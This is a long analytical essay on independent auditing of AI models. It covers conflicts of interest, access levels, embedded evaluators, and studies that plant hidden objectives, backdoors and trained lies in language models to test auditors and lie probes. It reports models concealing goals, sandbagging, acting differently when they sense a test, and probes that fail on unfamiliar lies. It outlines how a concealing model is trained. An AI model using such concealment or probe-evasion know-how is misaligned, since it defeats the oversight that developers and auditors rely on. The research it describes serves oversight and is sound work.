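An auditor commits to one analysis, which would find nothing wrong with 90% of honest models and 30% of dishonest ones. If the auditor reports that the analysis found nothing wrong, the probability that the model is honest rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

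If a developer runs four independent analyses of a model and publishes only the most favourable, its report could be word for word the same as one from a developer that ran a single analysis. An honest model will almost certainly pass at least one of the four. A deceptive model with a 30% chance of passing each analysis will pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A reader who starts at even odds and sees the clean result should therefore put the probability that the model is honest at only about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.76) = 57%.

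In practice, four analyses of one model would share data and methods, so the effect would be smaller. The reader also doesn't know whether the developer ran four analyses or one. If it ran only one, its report provides evidence as strong as the auditor's, but an honest developer can't easily prove it ran only one.

By the same reasoning, the conflict of interest that casts doubt on a developer's reassurances makes its bad news more convincing. In the example, the developer reports a problem only when all four analyses find one. All four do so for 24% of deceptive models and one honest model in 10,000, so the developer's admission is close to proof. When Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, readers have good reason to believe it.

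The argument is weakest in assuming that an outsider could produce "the same report" as the developer, because an outsider with poor access often can't. If the auditor's test finds nothing wrong with 70% of deceptive models instead of 30%, a clean result raises the probability that the model is honest to only 56%, slightly less than the developer's selected result does. Independence without access may therefore be worth very little, and the conflict of interest is a reason to give outsiders better access but not a reason to ignore what developers publish.

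Auditors also have their own interests. A safety non-profit may attract more attention and donations with an alarming finding than a dull one, and a commercial auditor may want to be hired again. But these interests don't all favor the same findings, so if a developer, a critical non-profit and a government institute all report that a probe works, a reader can trust the result more than if three teams at the developer had reported it.

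### What makes an auditor independent

Raji and colleagues warned in 2022 that calling someone a third-party auditor settles very little. If the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and need not act on the result, they argue, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal one. (The evidence on who pays comes mostly from other industries.)

One example is HireVue, which sold software for assessing job candidates and commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed documents about one of the company's assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Another hiring company, Pymetrics, helped its auditors frame their questions.

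Companies can also weaken an audit by filtering the evidence. An analysis of PwC's factory monitoring found that the accountancy firm's audits had missed major violations, partly because managers filtered the information and interviews beforehand. A developer that gives an auditor only a lie probe's scores similarly filters the evidence.

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They reject trade secrets as an excuse for denying access, because auditors receive some confidential information in all the audit systems they surveyed in other fields. They propose an oversight board to set the rules for auditors, accreditation for a wide range of groups (including journalists and law firms), and a register of audit results. The register would stop a company from commissioning three audits and publishing only the most favorable one. It would not reveal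 analyses that the company's own staff ran and dropped, unless the rules covered those too.

Raji and colleagues also give an example of an independent body that missed something important. The US standards agency NIST, which has no product to sell, regularly tested facial recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had done so in an audit called *Gender Shades*. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Its independence had not led it to check for this earlier, which is a reason to have several kinds of auditor. Raji and colleagues criticise laws that would give access only to academics.

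Their article concerns software for tasks such as hiring, policing and advertising, and much of its evidence comes from fields such as accounting and food safety. They describe that evidence as selective and incomplete. They also say that internal audits have value, but they object to relying on them alone.

Later work considers who the auditors will be. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) includes interpretability in what an audit can cover, and argues that the European Union needs audits by researchers and civil society groups. It classifies consultancies under contract with the developer, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second-party auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) gives a less hopeful account of the field's direction, finding that traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital largely drive algorithmic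 auditing. If that continues, the typical independent auditor may resemble an accounting firm more than a university laboratory.

### What outsiders can do with access

The experiment on o3 that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI is good evidence that outsiders can do interpretability work, which developers may doubt even if they accept the preceding arguments. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks.

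The misbehavior rate started at 13.2% for the removals and 24.5% for the insertions, presumably because the researchers removed remarks from reasoning that had them and inserted them into reasoning that didn't. If so, the results are consistent, since removing the remarks raised the rate to 24.2%, almost the same as for reasoning that had none to begin with. Inserting remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%, only about halfway to 13.2%, perhaps because an inserted sentence influences a model less than a conclusion it reached itself.

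The researchers edited the model's written reasoning, not its activations, so their method can't measure the effect of awareness that the model never writes down. The work did require more than ordinary access, since OpenAI does not show customers o3's raw reasoning. Because Apollo did the work jointly with OpenAI, it is better evidence of Apollo's skill than of its independence.

Outsiders have also worked with unfinished models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 from different stages of a training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. Even an auditor able to run this study could not have found the trend with access to only the released model.

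The skills objection also depends on insiders and outsiders being different people. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Goodfire, another of the organisations now working inside OpenAI, specialises in interpretability. Outsiders will know less about a company's systems when they arrive, but they can learn them.

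Staff numbers are a more serious limit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. That is about six months of one person's work per question. A team this size can't repeat everything a developer does, but it can pick the most important claims to check, as regulators do when they have too few inspectors.

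Auditors need fewer people to review a developer's existing work than to start from scratch. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. This kind of review is limited because the developer has already decided what to test, although Transluce can report on what the tests leave out.

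Whether independent audits can keep up with model releases depends on when the auditors start. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and the one for 5.2 in November, so a six-week review that began on release day would barely finish before the next model arrived. A review that began just before release would delay the launch. Auditors who start during training avoid both problems. Outsiders can also move quickly when the developer cooperates. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, appeared within two months of OpenAI's disclosure.

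Auditors with a permanent presence at a company may go easier on it as they get to know it. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient towards factories they had visited before. Rotating auditors would help, but each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

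## The case for developers investigating and outsiders checking

Because developers have better access but outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, a natural compromise is for the developer to do most of the interpretability work and for outsiders to test its claims with similar access. At least one developer, Anthropic, says it wants this. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see this material in confidence and publish their conclusions.

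The compromise also saves work, because testing a claim is usually easier than producing it. For example, a checker with white-box access could follow up Anthropic's suppression experiment on Mythos Preview by weakening only the model's internal representation of general suspicion toward the user, then seeing whether misuse rose as much as in the original experiment.

### What a check adds

The value of a check depends on what the outsider looks at. In the earlier made-up example, a developer published only the most favourable of four analyses, which left the chance that the model was honest at 57%.

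If an auditor repeats the published analysis and gets the same result, this rules out fraud and simple mistakes. But the 57% was calculated on the assumption that the report was accurate, so it stays the same. If the auditor instead picks a new analysis and the model passes, the figure rises to 80%. If the auditor sees the records of all four original analyses, the figure rises to 99% if all four were clean and falls below 1% if only the published one was. Real analyses overlap, so the changes would be smaller. Still, an auditor may learn more from the developer's records than from repeating its experiment.

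### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan for outside checking. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Private organisations would do most of the work because governments struggle to keep enough experts. Governments would set minimum standards and penalise negligent auditors.

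The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Its costs are loose estimates, and its dates are guesses made in January 2026 that assume early investment.

| Level | Access to the models | Cost | What auditors could still miss | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Inputs, outputs, written reasoning and output probabilities | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment | Already feasible |
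| AAL-2 | Grey-box access and samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, and the training data | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | The same, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

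At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they reproduce a sample of its internal evaluations, which can expose cherry-picking, and check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. Checking the model would be useful for interpretability because Anthropic's published evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot.

Auditors do comprehensive interpretability research only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-2, they may use some access to a model's internals to look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could therefore meet the near-term goal without outsiders testing most of its interpretability claims.

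Even a correct finding can mislead if readers apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing a company's best-behaved system and treating it as typical. A lie probe that works on the public model, for instance, may not work on a more capable model that the company uses only internally.

### Access parity

Several proposals from September 2026 would give outsiders deep access sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends "access parity", which means evaluators get the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could also ask for anything else, and the developer would need a specific reason to refuse.

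Apollo Research likewise asks for "employee-equivalent access" in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

A failed check is easier to interpret when outsiders have the same access as the developer. Suppose a developer reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a lie probe, and an outsider working from a small sample of scores gets 0.70. The probe may be worse than the developer thinks, or the sample may be unusual. With the developer's activations, data and code, the outsider could find out which.

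Parity gives outsiders only the access that the developer's own staff have. If a company's risk team never looks at activations, parity with that team gives an outsider little access to the model's internals. Using senior alignment researchers as the comparison helps, as does the right to request more access. Even good access doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Three evaluators with employee badges could have AAL-3 access for a month, but AAL-3 assurance takes several organisations and years of work.

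### Trying to falsify the developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. It focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. A follow-up, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely:

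1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers the same four areas.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. One attempt in the logs would refute the claim about internal use, but clean logs, however many, would not prove it, because the monitoring could have missed something. To check the claim about training, Apollo Research proposes a "training-run assessment", which can cover intermediate checkpoints, reward signals, training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

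Interpretability matters most for the claim about detection. Apollo wants models' written reasoning to stay legible so that people would notice subversion. But when Anthropic audited Mythos Preview, most of the test awareness it detected never appeared in the model's written reasoning. If subversive thoughts can also go unwritten, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss them, and evaluators would need the model's activations to estimate how often that happens.

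### Amodei's proposal

The idea of embedding evaluators got its biggest push from a developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
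3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators are mainly meant to make promises about pacing verifiable. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

Amodei also acknowledged the problem of selective reporting. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out this line as the essay's most important concession.

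Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is a little generous to his proposal, because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't simply ask them to leave. Evaluators who work at an AI company under a voluntary agreement are in a much weaker position.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Legislation would partly answer this objection, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law.

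### The open letter

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
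2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
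4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits for example, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one-on-one. There are exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The letter calls for conditions like these to be standardised and enforced. It cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example, and links to early adoption by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It says far more work is necessary.

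Some of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from more demand for evaluators, although its conditions would bind their organisations too. The letter allows a company to pay its evaluators an ordinary fee, whereas Brundage and colleagues require the money to come from someone else at AAL-3.

### Capture and redaction

Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites two critics of Amodei's plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that embedded auditors will get a badge and a desk, join the staff for Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

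Yet Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Both points are plausible, but they are in tension. An auditor may have to talk to a team to learn which probes it tried and dropped, but those conversations can also lead to friendships.

Using several organisations, as the letter proposes, makes it less likely that every evaluator will become lenient. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. Apollo's approach may also help, because evaluators who write down in advance what would falsify a claim have less room to be lenient. None of these measures removes the risk, and the finding that factory inspectors were more lenient on return visits suggests it is real.

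Embedding could also affect how the model behaves. Krywko reports that Transluce found frontier models adapting to the user's inferred identity and tending to give more cautious answers to employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but evaluators who work through employee accounts might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Signs that the model had recognised the person sometimes appeared in older models' reasoning but don't appear in that of newer ones, which is another reason for evaluators to look at activations.

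Amodei's terms let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Some redaction is hard to avoid because a detailed report on a security flaw could help someone steal the model's weights. The exception for proprietary information is more troubling for interpretability. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic traced the problem to the model's training data, and it regards training information as commercially sensitive. A redacted report on a similar fault could include the language switching but omit its cause, without breaking the rule about unfavourable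 findings.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether any redaction materially affects their conclusions. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work with the company. Terms like these would at least let readers know when something important was missing. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

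### Who sets the questions

If outsiders check only what a developer claims, the developer can avoid scrutiny by claiming less. For instance, an auditor who only verified the system card for Mythos 5.2 would have almost no claims to test about how evaluation awareness affects the model's behaviour.

Apollo avoids part of this problem by writing the list of claims itself, so a developer that can't make one of them reveals a weakness. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria, and at AAL-3 they could examine any area of concern. If a company refused access without adequate justification, auditors would count that against it. Charnock and colleagues start more narrowly, with the risks from companies' internal use of AI, but want later assessments to be broad enough to find "unknown unknowns".

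Still, an evaluator's list reflects that evaluator's worries. Apollo's four claims all concern subversion, and none would lead anyone to ask whether a model flatters its users. Embedding staff from several organisations widens the range of questions, but only a few organisations will ever have staff inside any one company.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter acknowledges this limit, saying that embedded evaluations should complement, not replace, greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. An outsider like peralice may never be embedded at Anthropic, but with controlled access to Fable 5.2's activations could test what happens when the model infers on its own that it is in a benchmark.

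## How much access to model internals improves an audit

The three positions differ first on whether outside auditors need access to a model's internals. If sending prompts and reading the answers is enough, an independent auditor can use much the same interface as a customer, and the developer gains little advantage from seeing the activations. If it isn't enough, auditors without internal access will miss problems that only the developer can find.

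Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for audits, at a time when outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mainly of sending prompts. They objected mainly that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which prompts the auditor thought of. Suppose an auditor samples 3,000 conversations at random and finds no failures. If the model failed in 0.1% of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But this applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase could pass all 3,000 if none of them included it.

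A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because models' explanations often don't match the reasons for their answers. And an outsider can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter on its output. That matters if someone steals the weights, because the filter wouldn't come with them.

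White-box access gives the auditor gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An auditor can use these gradients to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

All this shows which techniques each kind of access makes possible, but not how much they help an audit. Researchers have since begun to measure that by building models with known flaws and seeing which auditors find them.

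### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known of these tests. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams of people to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's replies during training in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and the researchers wanted a model that would exploit those biases whether or not users liked the result. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how to train one:

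1. The model reads invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations at the end of an answer.
2. Further training rewards it for exploiting most of these biases. The researchers leave a few out, to test whether the model has learned the general goal or only a list of habits.
3. A last round of training teaches it to hide the goal under questioning. This fits the goal itself, since one of the invented biases is that reward models punish any reply that admits to flaws in training.

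In the replication, the model also exploited the biases left out of its training, which suggests that it had learned the general goal.

Three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as evidence that access helps, because a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded and the team limited to API access (sending prompts through an interface) did not. This is weak evidence on its own, because if access had made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to API access.

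The game also doesn't separate the value of activations from the value of training data, because auditors had either both or neither. The training data contained documents that described the biases in plain English, so an auditor who searched it for the model's odd habits could come close to reading the answer. Real training data rarely describes the model's flaws. Even the interpretability work drew on those documents, because the sparse autoencoder in the original game had been trained on them.

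Later experiments suggest that both kinds of access helped. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent replayed the game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It won 13% of the time on its own, and 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic says the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, though it had developed the agent on the same game.

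In the replication, the researchers tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of its features became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. This is encouraging for auditors who can't see the training data. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

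Some black-box methods also worked on the original model. Having it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits produced information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, 50 samples would almost certainly include at least one with such information, although an auditor would still have to recognise it. The same method almost never worked on the replicated model. How much an auditor can learn from prompts alone therefore depends heavily on how well the model has learned to conceal its goal, and nobody knows how well a deceptive frontier model would do so.

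### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues treated access as one of three resources, along with data (how many queries the auditor can make) and compute (how large a probe the auditor can train). For each of three audit tasks, they trained probes with every combination of access, data and compute, and recorded how well each probe did. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor could make up for less of one resource with more of another.

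One task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The models were open-weight models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true or false, and the model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With more access, it also received a summary of the word probabilities, then the activations from the layer nearest the output, then those from deeper layers.

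The measure was AUROC, which is how often a lie scores higher than an honest reply. The averages below show how access and data trade off. Goyal and colleagues report three of them, and the fourth follows from their estimate that extra transcripts raise AUROC by about 0.17 without access to hidden layers.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
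| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe wrongly ranks a lie below an honest reply in 10 of every 100 pairs with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and in 8 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Access to a single layer of activations therefore reduces errors slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe gets 2 pairs in 100 wrong.

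Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. If this pattern holds for closed models, a developer could give auditors most of what they need to detect this kind of lie by sharing one layer's activations, without handing over the weights.

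However, the averages combine very different results from different models. A probe that read only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, where full access added 0.08, and 0.78 on Mistral, where it added 0.21. On Mistral, access to deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for missing layers. A rule that set the necessary access by testing one model could easily be wrong for another.

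### Unfamiliar lies

An auditor usually wants to catch lies that nobody instructed the model to tell. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested their probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lie. In one, a model denied knowing an answer it knew because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a wrong answer for a similar reason. In a third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself.

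With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. At 0.67, a probe given one lie and one honest reply rates the honest reply as more likely to be the lie about a third of the time. On the wrong-answer lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

More access sometimes made detection worse. For those wrong-answer lies, the score was highest when the probe used only the text and word probabilities, and fell when it also used activations. Adding transcripts beyond about 560 also tended to lower the score. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned the internal signs of an instruction to deceive, which are little help in detecting a lie told without one. More access gave the probes more of these irrelevant signs to learn.

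For a real audit, 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99. The developer's advantage may also be limited, because access to every layer doesn't help much without examples of the lies that matter, and the developer may lack those too.

### Fairness and false answers

The other two tasks used small classifiers that each took five inputs and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Goyal and colleagues trained more than 3,000 of these classifiers so that the probes could be trained on some and tested on others.

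In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large.

This is to be expected, since the gap is defined by the model's outputs. An auditor who only compared approval rates would have a standard error of up to about 0.1 with 50 people from each group, and about 0.01 with 5,000. The auditor needs more decisions, and the activations behind them add little.

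The remaining task was to catch a developer giving false answers. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and the bank instead shows the auditor a genuine approval that the model gave to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues made this substitution hard to detect by always picking the most similar input that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

An auditor who saw only the model's predictions scored 0.50, which is chance, and no amount of data or compute improved that. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output raised the score by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Early layers probably keep details about the applicant that later layers discard, so they can reveal that the answer belongs to someone else. With all of this access, the auditor's average score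 was still only about 0.69.

The test relies on the developer passing on real activations from the substituted input. A developer determined to cheat could try to fake the activations too, although faking several layers consistently would be harder than changing a yes to a no.

These two tasks involved tiny models, and the results may not carry over to language models with billions of weights. The lie detection task did use large models, but they were open-weight and the transcripts were a standard set. Training the probes for all three tasks required known right answers, which an auditor rarely has. The auditors could only read internal states, not steer the model, fine-tune it or search its training data, so the study didn't measure how much those kinds of access would help.

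### When black-box tools do better

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the auditing game. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. The versions differed in how they were trained to have the behaviour and how thoroughly they were trained not to reveal it. An AI agent questioned each model using a given set of tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

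With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It removed the chat format and had the model continue a variety of raw-text openings written by a helper model. Two other black-box tools, which made the model write the user's next message or begin its reply with chosen words, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The white-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the best black-box tool raised it to 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools lowered the agent's success by about 3.5 percentage points. With one tool, which steered the model towards honesty, the agent's success across all the models fell to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following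 these up.

One model criticised proposals to regulate AI. An auditing agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards regulation. But with the best black-box tools, it identified the behaviour in 15. For another model, which gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, none of the white-box tools helped.

This comparison may understate the value of internals relative to prompts. Without the helper model, the same black-box tools did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from the helper. Three of the white-box tools, by contrast, worked from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, the autoencoder flagged features about programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but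 the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable agent or a human expert might have understood the clue.

The best black-box tools may also have worked by recovering training data. They did best on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents, and having such a model continue raw text is a good way to make it repeat its training text. When the model that favoured Anthropic had to write the user's message, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training examples. If so, the results of *AuditBench* and the 2025 game are more consistent than they seem, because in both, seeing what the model had learned from helped the auditor a great deal.

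These tools also require more access than a customer usually gets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) classifies any method as black-box if it involves only choosing the input and sampling the output, but describes writing part of the user's turn as a non-standard form of access. An auditor with an ordinary chat window couldn't use this method, even though it reveals nothing about the weights or activations.

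Most of the *AuditBench* researchers work at Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship programme, and a developer might welcome the conclusion that outsiders can audit models without access to internals. But the researchers released the models and the agent, so anyone can rerun the comparison. *AuditBench* also cites an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were hiding their abilities.

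Black-box audits work especially well on small models with a known list of inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 32 models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for one group. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. When it could also load the weights of two neural networks, its description of them accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% without the weights.

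Finding the flaws was easier than avoiding false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 problems, and 60% failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the effects were real but too small to count. An auditor can vary each input in turn for a stroke model with 25 inputs, but nobody can do that with a language model's prompts.

### Comparing versions of a model

An auditor sometimes needs only a little information about a model's internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies sabotage in which an attacker slips examples into the fine-tuning data so that the model inserts a chosen name or sentence whenever it does a certain task. The auditor doesn't know the task or the inserted text.

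One auditing method compares the fine-tuned model with the original. For each of 141 tasks, it measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next word differ, and picks the three tasks with the largest differences. It then samples answers to those tasks and looks for text that keeps appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's. The method was tested on 216 sabotaged models. Comparing the models' hidden states did not locate the affected task any better than comparing their probabilities.

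Sun and colleagues call this black-box auditing, but an auditor who sees probabilities has grey-box access. The method also needs the model as it was before fine-tuning, which developers of closed models seldom share. An auditor might therefore gain more from access to that earlier version than from the final model's activations.

Letting auditors change a model may help in other cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how training a small number of a model's parameters on a fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours, even though the auditor didn't know their triggers. This answers the objection about trigger phrases that random sampling would miss. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with others.

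### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The strongest reason to look inside a model is that the same words can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. If two models both deny having a secret goal and only one has it, a transcript of the denial can't show which is lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built this situation in *Telling FIBS* and hid the models' written reasoning. Their activation probe distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

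Earlier results had been much less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors first on models prompted to lie, then on 13 models that had learned through training to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's sex. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

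Two probes that read activations scored 0.85 and 0.81 on prompted lies but only 0.52 and 0.65 on trained lies. A detector based on output probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Another AI model, which read the tested model's written reasoning, did best on trained lies, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning showed that the tested model knew the truth, which favored any detector that could read that reasoning.

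Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result. A well-known probe had reportedly caught 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary replies. They found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and the corrected detection rate was 73.2%. They could find the error only because the code was public.

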